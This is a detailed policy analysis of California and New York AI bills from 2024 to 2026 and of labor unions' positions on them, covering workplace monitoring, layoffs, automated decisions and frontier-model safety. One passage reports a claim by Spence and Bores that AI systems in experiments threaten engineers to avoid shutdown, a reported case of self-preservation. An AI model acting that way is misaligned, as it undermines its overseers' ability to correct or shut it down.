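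It's hard to tell how much labor's threat over 2028 influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 947. He vetoed SB 7 before the threat and signed SB 947 after it, but SB 947 also lacked the provisions he had criticized. Gonzalez herself thought public attitudes to AI had changed since the veto.

### Layoffs and surveillance

SB 951 by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, which the federation also sponsored, deals with workers who lose their jobs to AI. The state's Cal/WARN law already requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. The first version of SB 951 would have required 90 days' notice when AI was the cause. By July the bill called for 60 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). That version would also have made employers tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because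 of AI, and let laid-off workers at larger employers bid first on other openings.

The signed version of SB 951 is much simpler and gives workers no extra time to find another job. Employers must add information about AI to the notices that Cal/WARN already requires if AI or automation "wholly or substantially" caused the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law also directs the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring.

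The Chamber had called the bill premature because Newsom had already ordered a review of Cal/WARN, due later in the year. Sarah Dukett, who led a group of local governments opposing the bill, pointed out that public agencies weren't subject to Cal/WARN. Gonzalez answered that the state needed accurate data from both public and private employers on "which jobs are being lost to AI".

The data collected under SB 951 could overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs, depending on what employers choose to report. Assembly staff cited a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers in which 59 percent said they played up AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". An employer that exaggerates AI's role to investors might have reason to downplay it in a notice to its workers and the government.

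The two surveillance laws are narrow. AB 1331 (2025) generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, restricts AI tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Gonzalez called such monitoring "an AI strip-search".

Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. AB 1883 seems to target such tools, though lawyers may well argue about whether scoring empathy counts as inferring an emotion.

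The strongest objection to AB 1883 concerned safety. Andrea Lynch of the Chamber told a Senate committee that many employers use security systems that detect raised voices or distress and raise an alarm before anybody gets hurt. These systems infer emotion, which the bill restricts. Gonzalez replied that employers could keep the cameras they had always used. Her reply doesn't address Lynch's example, because ordinary cameras don't detect distress. County governments worried instead that the bill would restrict facial recognition, and they began to reconsider their opposition after Bryan narrowed it to emotions and neural data.

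### Why labor opposed SB 1248

Labor didn't back every bill that kept a human involved in automated decisions. In 2026, Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1248, which would have set rules for state agencies that use automated systems to handle benefits and professional licenses. The bill would have required a human to review a case before an agency could use software to deny someone food aid or a nursing license. The federation, SEIU and AFSCME, which represents public employees, all opposed it.

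Cabaldon's case was mostly about delays. Families can wait weeks or months for food aid or health coverage, and he argued that software could approve the easy applications and leave caseworkers more time for the difficult ones. He cited Medicaid programs in which automation had raised successful renewals by 21.6 percentage points. He also said that some agencies were already using such systems and would keep using them without the legislature's oversight if it did nothing.

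The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026) quotes a letter in which the unions answered that public workers had to be "in command", not just "in the loop". They complained that the bill required human review only when the system suggested a denial, and never explained what a proper review involved. They also warned that automation could lead to closer monitoring of state workers and eventually to the loss of their jobs.

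SEIU's lobbyist, Beth Malinowski, gave senators two more reasons, as Melhado reported in *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails* (2026). She said Cabaldon had not consulted labor enough, and that the bill could interfere with contract talks between the state and SEIU Local 1000, due to start that week. Cabaldon said he did not intend to interfere. SB 1248 stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 14, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

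The unions' complaint about human review could also apply to their own bill, SB 947. It too requires a human check only on decisions that go against someone, and its final version leaves much of the method to the employer. But the unions were defending workers in both cases. SB 947 protects workers evaluated by software, while SB 1248 would have set terms for using software to do part of state workers' jobs. Applicants for food aid might have preferred a faster answer, with a human check before any refusal.

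This helps explain why unions found it fairly easy to support SB 1047 and SB 53. Neither bill would have changed how a caseworker or janitor does their job, so members had little to argue about.

### A warehouse example

SB 947 and SB 53 address different problems, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a warehouse in Stockton uses a tool called ShiftScore to discipline its workers. A small software company built ShiftScore on a frontier model that it pays a large AI developer to use. The tool reads scanner logs and absence records, gives each worker a score out of 100, and recommends warnings and dismissals. In August 2027, it recommends dismissing Ana, a worker whose scans have dropped sharply over the past two weeks.

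ShiftScore counts as an automated decision system under SB 947, because its scores help the warehouse make decisions that materially affect people. It would count even if it ran on a simple statistical model. The warehouse then has to follow these steps:

1. It may not dismiss Ana on the tool's recommendation alone.
2. If it primarily relies on the recommendation, it must have a person corroborate it. Her supervisor could check her personnel file, talk to witnesses or go back to the scanner logs.
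3. If the supervisor finds that Ana's scanner was broken for most of those two weeks, the score is misleading and the warehouse may not use it against her.
4. If the score holds up, the warehouse may dismiss her. It must give her a separate written notice at the same time, which explains that it primarily relied on an automated system, that a human corroborated the result and whom she can contact.
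5. If Ana asks, it must describe the data about her that the tool used. It may not retaliate against her for asking.

Ana can complain to the Labor Commissioner if the warehouse skips a step, but she can't sue under SB 947. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large warehouse unless it breaks the rules many times. The warehouse might also argue that the score was only one factor among several. That argument could work because SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", but the warehouse would have to prove it.

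SB 53 regulates the company that developed the frontier model. Ana's dismissal doesn't trigger any of that company's duties on disclosure, incident reporting or whistleblowers. Even if thousands of people across the state were wrongly fired because of ShiftScore, that would not be the kind of catastrophe the law addresses.

Someone might also use the same frontier model to help build a biological weapon. SB 53 was written with that danger in mind. SB 947 doesn't address it, and the warehouse would have no duties in the matter under either law.

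Both laws largely leave out the company that made ShiftScore, because it isn't Ana's employer and didn't train a frontier model. The May version of SB 947 would have let Ana learn the names of the tool and its maker by asking for her data, but the signed law dropped that provision.

If an AI developer relied on software to fire an engineer who had reported a catastrophic danger, the engineer might be able to invoke both laws.

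### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Some critics argue that bills about catastrophic risk distract from the harms AI is already causing. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, before any of these bills, in a published reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harms, including the exploitation of workers.

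After Newsom signed the 2026 bills, Annette Bernhardt, who directs the Technology and Work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, described the gap in workplace law on employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management. "Right now, it's the wild west," she said in Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026). SB 53 had been in force for nine months by then and had done nothing to close this gap, though Bernhardt wasn't criticizing that law.

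The tools that misjudge workers may also be far too simple for a frontier law to cover. In the June analysis of SB 947, Assembly staff quoted the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that AI used to make predictions about people "often does not work at all". Staff also described delivery-van cameras that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, costing some drivers their bonuses. Building such a system probably took a tiny fraction of the computing power at which SB 53 begins to apply, so lawmakers could make that law much stricter without helping those drivers.

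This is a good argument for passing workplace laws but a weaker one against safety laws, because a law can be worth having without addressing every harm. The 2026 hacking incident at OpenAI has also made it harder to call the risks hypothetical.

The other side answers that the two kinds of law complement each other. The National Association of Voice Actors and Christian Nunes of NOW took roughly that view in 2024, when they backed both SB 1047 and action against deepfakes. The federation acted on it in September 2025, when it lobbied for SB 7 while listed as a supporter of SB 53. The warehouse example supports this view, since SB 53 doesn't weaken any of Ana's rights and SB 947 doesn't burden safety work.

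Newsom's decisions from 2024 to 2026 show no clear sign that one cause did well at the other's expense, though the two could still compete for a governor's goodwill. In 2024 he signed SAG-AFTRA's replica bills and vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 he did the reverse, signing SB 53 in September and vetoing SB 7 two weeks later. In September 2026 he approved measures of both kinds. He signed the worker bills, a law requiring risk assessments for chatbots, and an order to consult experts on stronger oversight of the AI industry, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

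The workplace bills and the safety bills may compete for unions' time. The federation spent two years getting SB 947 signed, during which it faced a veto, publicly threatened a likely presidential candidate and lost most of the bill's stronger provisions. A union could support SB 53 just by filing a position. Unions may have sincerely supported the safety bills, but they never had to choose between those bills and SB 947.

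## What Wiener's bills offered labor and who supported SB 53

The California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the District Council of Iron Workers supported SB 53 in 2025. SEIU California and the Iron Workers had also backed SB 1047 the year before, and that bill's sponsors said the federation had too. The sponsors also named the UFCW and SAG-AFTRA as supporters in 2024, but neither appears on SB 53's support lists, which include no new unions.

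| Labor body | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers' district council | On the support list by April 2, 2024 | On the support list by July 16, 2025 |
| SEIU California | On the support list by June 18, 2024 | On the support list by July 16, 2025 |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Supporter according to the sponsors, September 2024 | Signed a letter on August 7, 2025 |
| UFCW | Supporter according to the sponsors, September 2024 | No known support |
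| SAG-AFTRA | Wrote to Newsom in September 2024 | No known support |

### When each union joined

The March 27, 2025 version of SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies and the plan for CalCompute. It did not yet require the companies to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The whistleblower protections and CalCompute were probably the parts of SB 1047 with the most appeal for unions, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the April 8 hearing, lists 16 supporters and no union. Nobody had written to the committee in opposition, so the sponsoring organizations had little reason to look for allies.

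By July 8, Wiener had added the transparency duties that Newsom's working group had recommended in June. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, now opposed the bill unless he amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing, lists SEIU California and the Iron Workers among the bill's 40 supporters. The two unions could have signed on at any point after early April, but union support certainly mattered more in July than it had in the spring. The committee staff's summary described the supporters as technology advocacy groups and didn't mention labor.

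The federation was the last to join. It was not on the July 16 support list, but three weeks later Ivan Fernandez signed for it on a letter from 34 supporters to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Keith Dunn signed for the Iron Workers. SEIU did not sign the letter but stayed on the support lists.

The letter, which Encode (2025) published, mostly shows how SB 53 follows the working group's recommendations, and it also argues that the bill would cost the state little. It describes CalCompute as a resource for academics and startups, but never mentions jobs or unions or explains why a union would want the bill. The three sponsoring organizations signed first and probably wrote the letter, so the federation's signature is good evidence that it supported SB 53 but poor evidence of why.

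The federation was probably lobbying the same committee for SB 7 that month, since McNerney was cutting that bill to reduce its cost. A lobbyist with their own bill before the committee might well have preferred not to bring up someone else's, so the federation's support for SB 53 suggests it saw some value in the bill or in Wiener's goodwill. But it showed that support by adding its name to a joint letter, which is about the least a supporter can do.

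The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still lists all three labor bodies as supporters, on a list that staff verified on September 9. It also lists the California Democratic Party, whose support may have mattered as much to Democratic legislators as any one union's.

Unions were much less visible once the bill reached Newsom. Encode (2025) and 22 other groups, none of them a union, wrote to him on September 24 urging him to sign. Many of the signers worked on children's safety or privacy, and they based their case on the failures of social media, so perhaps nobody asked a union to join. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quoted eight supporters, who were researchers, company founders and heads of nonprofits. A year earlier, Wiener had praised a coalition that included Hollywood. Newsom had worried about innovation in his last veto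 message, so startup founders were perhaps more useful to quote.

### SAG-AFTRA's absence

SAG-AFTRA is on neither the Senate's nor the Assembly's September list. That doesn't rule out support, because the union was also missing from the 2024 committee lists but wrote to Newsom that September. However, it has no known letter or public statement about SB 53 from 2025.

The union worked on bills closer to its members' interests. In March, SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced that it was sponsoring AB 412, which would make AI developers more open about the copyrighted work they use in training. In October it thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* (2025).

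The union is unlikely to have turned against AI safety bills, since Sean Astin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, was its president by October 2025. It also had a contact in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 412, who chaired the privacy committee that heard SB 53, so registering support would have been easy.

More likely, SB 53 needed the union's support less. The bill followed the advice of Newsom's own working group, so he would have needed less public persuasion than in 2024. SAG-AFTRA may also have written to Newsom privately. Its public silence is some evidence against a standing arrangement with Wiener, since a partner would probably have publicly supported his second bill.

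### What CalCompute gave unions

SB 53's clearest offer to labor is in its section on CalCompute, a planned computing cluster. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), assigns the planning to a consortium of 14 members, three of whom represent "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium must follow relevant labor and workforce laws. Its report to the legislature must analyze the state's technology workforce and recommend how CalCompute can "prioritize the use of the current public sector workforce".

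These clauses give labor less than they may seem to. The Speaker of the Assembly chooses the three labor members, but the Secretary of Government Operations, who works for the governor, chooses eight of the 14 members, a majority. Members are unpaid. The consortium must submit its report by January 1, 2027, and dissolves when it does. None of this takes effect unless the legislature funds it. The clause on labor law adds little, because a state body would have to obey the law anyway.

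The clause on the public-sector workforce has the most practical value. CalCompute would need people to run it, and SEIU represents many public employees who might want the state to use its own staff before hiring a company. But the law only calls for recommendations. The Government Operations Agency expected to need $2.5 million for the consortium's work. It planned to give much of that work to contract workers because the deadline was short, so contractors might have helped write the recommendations on giving priority to public employees.

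Industry seems to have objected little to these clauses. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute even in its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, according to the April analysis that CalMatters hosts. Wiener could therefore offer unions a place in the project without losing anyone's support.

### When the clauses appeared

In June 2024, SB 1047 had no seats for labor. According to the June analysis on CalMatters, the Department of Technology was to plan CalCompute with consultants, including people from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and private companies. The plan had to consider how CalCompute might help keep technology professionals in the public workforce, an early and weaker version of the later clause. Wiener had promised the committee that he would work on placing CalCompute within the state's university system.

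A consortium had replaced the consultants by the time SB 1047 passed in August. SB 53 had a consortium from the start, and by March 27, 2025 its text included the clauses on labor law and the public-sector workforce. The labor seats were in the bill by July 8 at the latest. They were probably in the March version too, since the April analysis describes a 14-member body with three members chosen by the Speaker, though it doesn't specify whom the Speaker had to pick.

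Wiener most likely copied the whole section from the last version of SB 1047. If so, the labor clauses date from the summer of 2024, between the June hearing and the final vote.

This timing makes it unlikely that Wiener simply traded labor seats for union support. The Iron Workers supported SB 1047 by April 2024 and SEIU by June, when the bill had no labor seats, so he could have made that trade only by promising the seats privately. He also didn't add the clauses in the summer of 2025 to win over the federation, because they were already in the bill when the federation signed on. SEIU could still have asked for them in the summer of 2024, once it was a supporter and Wiener was rewriting the section.

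### Who asked for the clauses

No union has asked Wiener for any of these clauses in a public letter or statement. The table separates what is documented from what is only likely, and it includes the whistleblower protections, which also appeal to unions on principle.

| Clause | In the text by | Documented advocates | Did a union ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | April 2024 (SB 1047) | SB 53's sponsoring organizations and Newsom's working group | Unknown |
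| Seats for labor | July 2025 (SB 53), probably earlier | None | Likely |
| Priority for public-sector workers | March 2025 (SB 53), probably earlier | None | Likely |
| Compliance with labor law | March 2025 (SB 53), probably earlier | None | Unknown |

Unions probably asked for the seats, since AI safety groups and startups had no obvious reason to give labor three places on a computing project. But Wiener's staff could also have added the seats without being asked. Democratic legislators know that unions like to have representatives on public bodies, and adding seats is an easy way to please them. The staff could have added the clause on public-sector workers for the same reason, although its wording is close to what a public employees' union would ask for. The clause on labor law is so routine that a legislative lawyer might have put it in.

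Economic Security California Action, a group outside labor, publicly championed CalCompute. When the Senate passed SB 1047, the group mentioned the computing cluster in the subheading of its statement (Economic Security California Action, 2024). When Newsom signed SB 53, it called CalCompute "a public option for computing power". Labor may have gained its seats simply because this group had already put a public project in the bill.

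### Whistleblower protection

The April 2024 version of SB 1047 barred developers from punishing employees who told the attorney general that their company was breaking the bill's rules. Wiener strengthened the protection that summer. Under the final text on CalMatters, employees could also report to the Labor Commissioner. They could do so even if their company had broken no law, as long as they reasonably believed a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's definition of employees included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on managing that risk.

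It's not known who asked for these additions. Unions would likely favor a rule that protects workers who report danger, and they often deal with the Labor Commissioner. But there was also pressure from inside the AI companies. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public, and the Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a passage from it. In 2025, SB 53's sponsoring organizations argued for the protections at length, writing that engineers would probably be the first to notice a dangerous product and that broad secrecy agreements could keep them from reporting it.

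Under SB 53, a covered employee can sue a developer for retaliation. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher after she warns the attorney general that it is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. She first has to show that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The court can also issue temporary orders while the case is pending if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

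Ana, the warehouse worker in the earlier example, does not have the researcher's right to sue. The May 2026 version of SB 947 would have let workers sue for damages, but the signed version left that out. The researcher is protected by SB 53, which covers only a tiny group of employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Few if any of them are likely to be in SEIU or the Iron Workers.

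### The September amendments

Wiener narrowed SB 53 with heavy amendments on September 5, 2025, about a week before the legislature finished its work. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 kinds of change, almost all of which favored developers. The table compares some of the main provisions with SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in August 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
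|---|---|---|---|
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on risk |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of a model's computing cost, then 30 percent for later violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | No revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |

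Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for a newly trained model, since the bill covered only new models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. It would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's penalty can also apply to a missing document or a late incident report, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

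Other amendments took away the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers, and let developers keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, though they must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the final text also broadened the definition of a catastrophe. In July the bill had defined one as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the final text lowered the number of deaths or injuries to 50.

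Bauer-Kahan's committee added the audits to the bill in July, along with the revenue threshold, and they stayed in it for only seven weeks. The federation signed the August letter to Wicks, which described the audits as one of the bill's features, but within a month it was supporting a bill without them.

The amendments also barred cities and counties from enforcing any rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Unions have reason to dislike such clauses because they sometimes win in a friendly city what they can't win from the state. But this one wouldn't stop a city from regulating software that schedules or disciplines workers. The May 2026 version of SB 947, the federation's own bill, would have left in force local laws that protected workers at least as well as the bill did.

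### How contractors lost protection

The loss of protection for contractors was the change closest to labor's usual concerns. In July the Chamber of Commerce had objected that SB 53 counted contractors as employees, which it said created "unnecessary risks of misclassification later". Misclassification means treating workers as contractors when the law would consider them employees, and California unions have fought employers over it for years. The Chamber suggested that Wiener instead define a "covered person" to include both employees and contractors.

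Wiener created a new term, "covered employee", that excluded contractors. On this point, the final text gave business more than the Chamber's July letter had requested. Those who lost protection include outside auditors and red-teamers, who test a model by trying to make it misbehave.

The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the narrower definition. Wiener told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details. When it asked his office which people and organizations were involved, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". The Senate Rules Committee released letters that groups had sent to other committees, but no communications with Wiener's office.

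The newspaper still found good evidence of industry's influence. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers might do them. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Newsom's administration was probably involved too. In the signing announcement, Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

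SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that a company has violated it, for example by ignoring its own safety framework, even if no one has been hurt. It also leaves in place an older law that protects employees in any job who report lawbreaking. The newspaper was therefore too harsh when it concluded that SB 53 protects employees who raise a safety problem before harm occurs only if they predict a catastrophe. But SB 53 doesn't protect employees outside the safety team, or contractors, who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

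### Whether any union objected

No union is known to have objected to the September amendments or withdrawn its support. All three labor bodies were still on the Senate's list of supporters four days after the amendments, and on the list in the September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) two days after that. But the lists are weak evidence of what a union thought of the new text, because they also included groups with reservations. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns on surveillance, said the law was "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another on AI safety.

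The Public Press quoted no union in its investigation. SEIU or the federation may have complained to Wiener privately, or may not have noticed the late change. They may also have had little reason to fight it, since most of the contractors who lost protection were probably not their members and SB 7 was coming to a final vote the same week. A public complaint might have put SB 53 at risk without restoring the contractors' protection.

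In September, industry got the narrower bill it had been asking for since July, but TechNet and the Chamber wanted more changes and remained opposed. Anthropic, which had not been on the July list, supported the bill by September. Labor kept its seats and the other CalCompute clauses, which no company is known to have opposed.

### Wiener's votes on union bills

Wiener could also have rewarded unions by supporting their own bills. He voted for SB 947 on April 20, 2026, when the Senate's privacy committee approved it 7 to 2, according to the floor analysis that GovBuddy hosts. All seven Democrats voted yes and both Republicans voted no, so the bill would have passed that committee without his vote.

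Judging by the vote totals, he probably voted for SB 7 as well. The Senate gave that bill final approval by 28 to 9 in September 2025, when Democrats held 30 of the chamber's 40 seats, so nearly all of them must have voted yes. His vote wouldn't have changed the result. There is no evidence that he co-authored either bill, though the floor analysis of SB 947 lists the author as McNerney "et al." without naming the others.

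These votes are weak evidence that Wiener owed the unions anything, because they were normal for a San Francisco Democrat, and by April 2026 he was also running for Congress. He isn't known to have broken with his party for the unions that backed SB 1047 and SB 53, or to have taken up a union bill that other Democrats were avoiding.

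## New York's RAISE Act and the search for union support

The Public Employees Federation (PEF), which represents professional, scientific and technical employees of New York State, is the only union known to have publicly endorsed the RAISE Act by name. Its president, Wayne Spence, argued for the bill with Alex Bores in the Buffalo News on November 14, 2025. The legislature had passed the bill five months earlier, so PEF was appealing to the governor, as SAG-AFTRA had done with SB 1047.

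Unlike Newsom, Hochul could still negotiate changes to the bill's text. She had done so for roughly one in seven bills, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). A union that spoke up in November could therefore have asked her to change the bill as well as sign it.

Some unions may have backed RAISE earlier. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* listed "labor groups" among the bill's supporters but didn't name any. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported the bill. It gave AI safety groups, startups, venture capital firms and independent experts as examples of supporters. The other supporters could include one or two unions, but New York doesn't publish lists of supporters that would confirm this.

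### What Spence and Bores argued

Bores and Spence (2025), in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, began with public employees' duty to keep people safe and healthy. They warned that AI models can already help someone develop dangerous viruses, and that in experiments AI systems often threaten engineers to avoid being shut down. They gave no source for either claim. They argued that RAISE would require the most advanced developers to follow safety protocols and report problems promptly, and would keep the state informed enough to respond.

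They compared the bill to building codes, which "don't stop construction", and to inspections for asbestos and lead. They also recalled that governments had acted too late on financial markets, data privacy and social media.

In the article, Spence and Bores presented state workers as the people who protect the public from a disaster. They did not mention layoffs, surveillance or what AI might do to state jobs, which is unusual for a union president writing about AI. Their description of state workers fits PEF fairly well, because its members include nurses, engineers and scientists, some of whom would presumably have to deal with an outbreak. Under the version of the bill that had passed, developers would have reported safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. A union of state employees may also like laws that state agencies enforce, because enforcement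 requires staff, but Spence and Bores did not make that argument.

It's not known which of them wrote the article. Its language is close to the sponsors' own statements, so Bores's office may well have drafted it. PEF republished it a week later (Spence and Bores 2025), which suggests that Spence was speaking for the union and not just for himself.

Spence's name was useful to Bores because opponents were warning about job losses. According to Transformer, the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran ads on X saying that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs in New York. In December, the political committee Leading the Future said RAISE would "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. A union president is well placed to answer that charge, though the article carrying Spence's name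 didn't address it directly. Bores had also announced in October that he was running for Congress, which gave him a second reason to want a union leader's support.

The article may have been part of a wider campaign. A day earlier, Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) had asked readers to email Hochul through a site set up to support the bill. Dance/NYC is a service organization for dancers, not a union, but it made more of a labor argument than Spence did. Although RAISE itself does not protect dancers from the theft and replacement of their creative work, Dance/NYC wrote that they need such protection and that the bill would lay the groundwork for it.

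### Where other unions stood

The New York State AFL-CIO, which later endorsed Bores, came closest to joining PEF in supporting RAISE. It posted the article on its website and listed RAISE in the responsible AI section of its *2025 End of Session Report*. But the entry describes the bill without saying that the federation supported it. The report also includes laws that the federation had reason to follow but not to support, such as a prison reform from which legislators had removed a provision attacking union disciplinary procedures. Most of the other entries are bills that labor favored, so the federation was probably friendly to RAISE, but it doesn't seem to have put much effort into it.

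RAISE is also missing from the federation's AI agenda. The New York State AFL-CIO's *Protecting Workers from the Negative Job Impact of Artificial Intelligence* sets out five policy positions, on workplace monitoring, layoffs, a tax on companies that replace workers, driverless vehicles and entertainment. On June 9, 2025, three days before RAISE passed, the federation's *Legislative Alert* (2025) led with a bill on the powers of the state's labor board. The federation feared that the Trump administration was dismantling the national board, which was understandably a more urgent concern for it than frontier models.

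Other large unions show the same pattern:

- DC 37, New York City's largest municipal union, had Bores on a panel about AI at its leadership summit on January 24, 2026. Yet the list of AI bills the union supported, given by Rodriguez (2026), in *Making AI Work for Labor*, doesn't include RAISE.
- The Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), which represents state and local government workers, didn't mention RAISE in its summary of the 2025 session. CSEA (2025) began that summary with a different AI bill, on public employees' jobs.
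- District 1 of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) has no known position on RAISE. The CWA District 1's *2025 New York Legislative & Budget Agenda* opens with higher taxes on corporations and the wealthy.

The state's teachers' and health care unions also have no known letters or statements on RAISE. None of these unions is known to have opposed the bill.

The sponsors named no union in three statements where it would have been natural to claim union support. These were *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), published that September, and their joint statement when Hochul signed the bill. If a large union had worked for RAISE before it passed, the sponsors would have had every reason to thank it. All three statements quote a warning from the International AI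 Safety Report about "large-scale labour market impacts", but none explains how RAISE would reduce them, and it's hard to see how it could.

### The LOADinG Act

New York's unions cared far more about the LOADinG Act of 2024 than about the RAISE Act. The LOADinG Act (short for Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) regulates how state agencies use AI. When it passed, Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, listed it among the union movement's "critical priorities" and said it would ensure human oversight and prohibit agencies from displacing workers with AI. When Hochul signed it, he thanked its sponsors, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Steven Otis.

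According to Rodriguez, the act bars state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public services, or in ways that affect people's rights, unless a law explicitly allows it. It also protects the staff of state agencies and public authorities from losing their jobs to AI.

Unions worked in 2025 to extend the act to local governments, school districts and the public universities. CSEA said the new bill would protect their employees from layoffs, terminations and cuts in hours or pay due to AI. MultiState reported that public bodies would also have to publish an inventory of their automated tools and assess the tools' impact. The extension took effect on December 19, 2025, the day Hochul signed RAISE.

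DC 37's complaints show why public employees wanted such a law. Its executive director, Henry Garrido, told a state senate committee in January 2026 that the contractor Maximus had wrongly processed over 30,000 cases with an AI program. Union members then had to work overtime to fix the errors. He also cited an audit that found a tool at the city's child welfare agency had been trained on decade-old data. The clerks who decide on food aid and Medicaid belong to one of DC 37's locals, so bad software can harm their clients and threaten their jobs. RAISE deals only with catastrophes, so it wouldn't help with either problem.

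The LOADinG Act may also help explain why PEF was the union that publicly supported RAISE. PEF mostly represents state employees, whom the first act already protected. CSEA and DC 37 have many members in local government, and in November 2025 they were still waiting for Hochul to sign the extension. PEF had less to lose by asking her for something else. SAG-AFTRA was in a similar position in September 2024, after its own bills passed.

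### Bills on layoffs, monitoring and replicas

For workers outside government, New York unions have had more success with bills that protect performers and journalists than with bills that would bind employers in general. The table lists the main AI bills that unions backed in 2025 and 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| LOADinG extension | Protect local government, school and public university staff from displacement by AI | Law since December 2025 |
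| Synthetic performers | Make advertisers disclose computer-generated performers | Signed in 2025, in force since June 2026 |
| Right of publicity | Require heirs' consent for digital replicas of the dead in films and similar works | Law since December 2025 |
| NY FAIR News Act | Require news organizations to disclose AI-generated news | Passed both houses |
| BOT Act | Limit electronic monitoring and require human oversight of AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion | In committee in early 2026 |
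| Annual AI reports (S8706B) | Make employers with 50 or more workers report how AI affects their workforce | Pending in May 2026 |
| AI WARN Act | Require notice of job cuts caused by AI | Not known to have passed |
| Workforce Stabilization Act | Require job impact reports and tax companies that replace 15 or more workers with AI | Not known to have passed |

The BOT Act, short for Boundaries on Technology, is the closest New York equivalent of California's SB 947. Employers would have to give workers written notice of electronic monitoring and let them see the data. Rodriguez calls the bill an AFL-CIO priority. It would affect offices, hospitals and warehouses across the state, so it would probably face the same kind of business opposition as McNerney's bills.

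The two layoff proposals go further than anything California passed in 2026. The Workforce Stabilization Act would put a 2 percent corporate income tax on companies that use AI to replace 15 or more employees, and spend part of the money on retraining. The AI WARN Act would let the state take back public subsidies from employers whose use of AI caused excessive job losses, and bar those employers from government contracts.

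By May 2026 the state federation was backing a milder measure. In the New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026), Cilento asked legislators to pass S8706B, which would only require annual public reports. He argued that policymakers needed reliable information from employers before they could decide what to regulate. A tax is unlikely to work unless the state knows which jobs AI has replaced, so the federation may see the reports as a first step.

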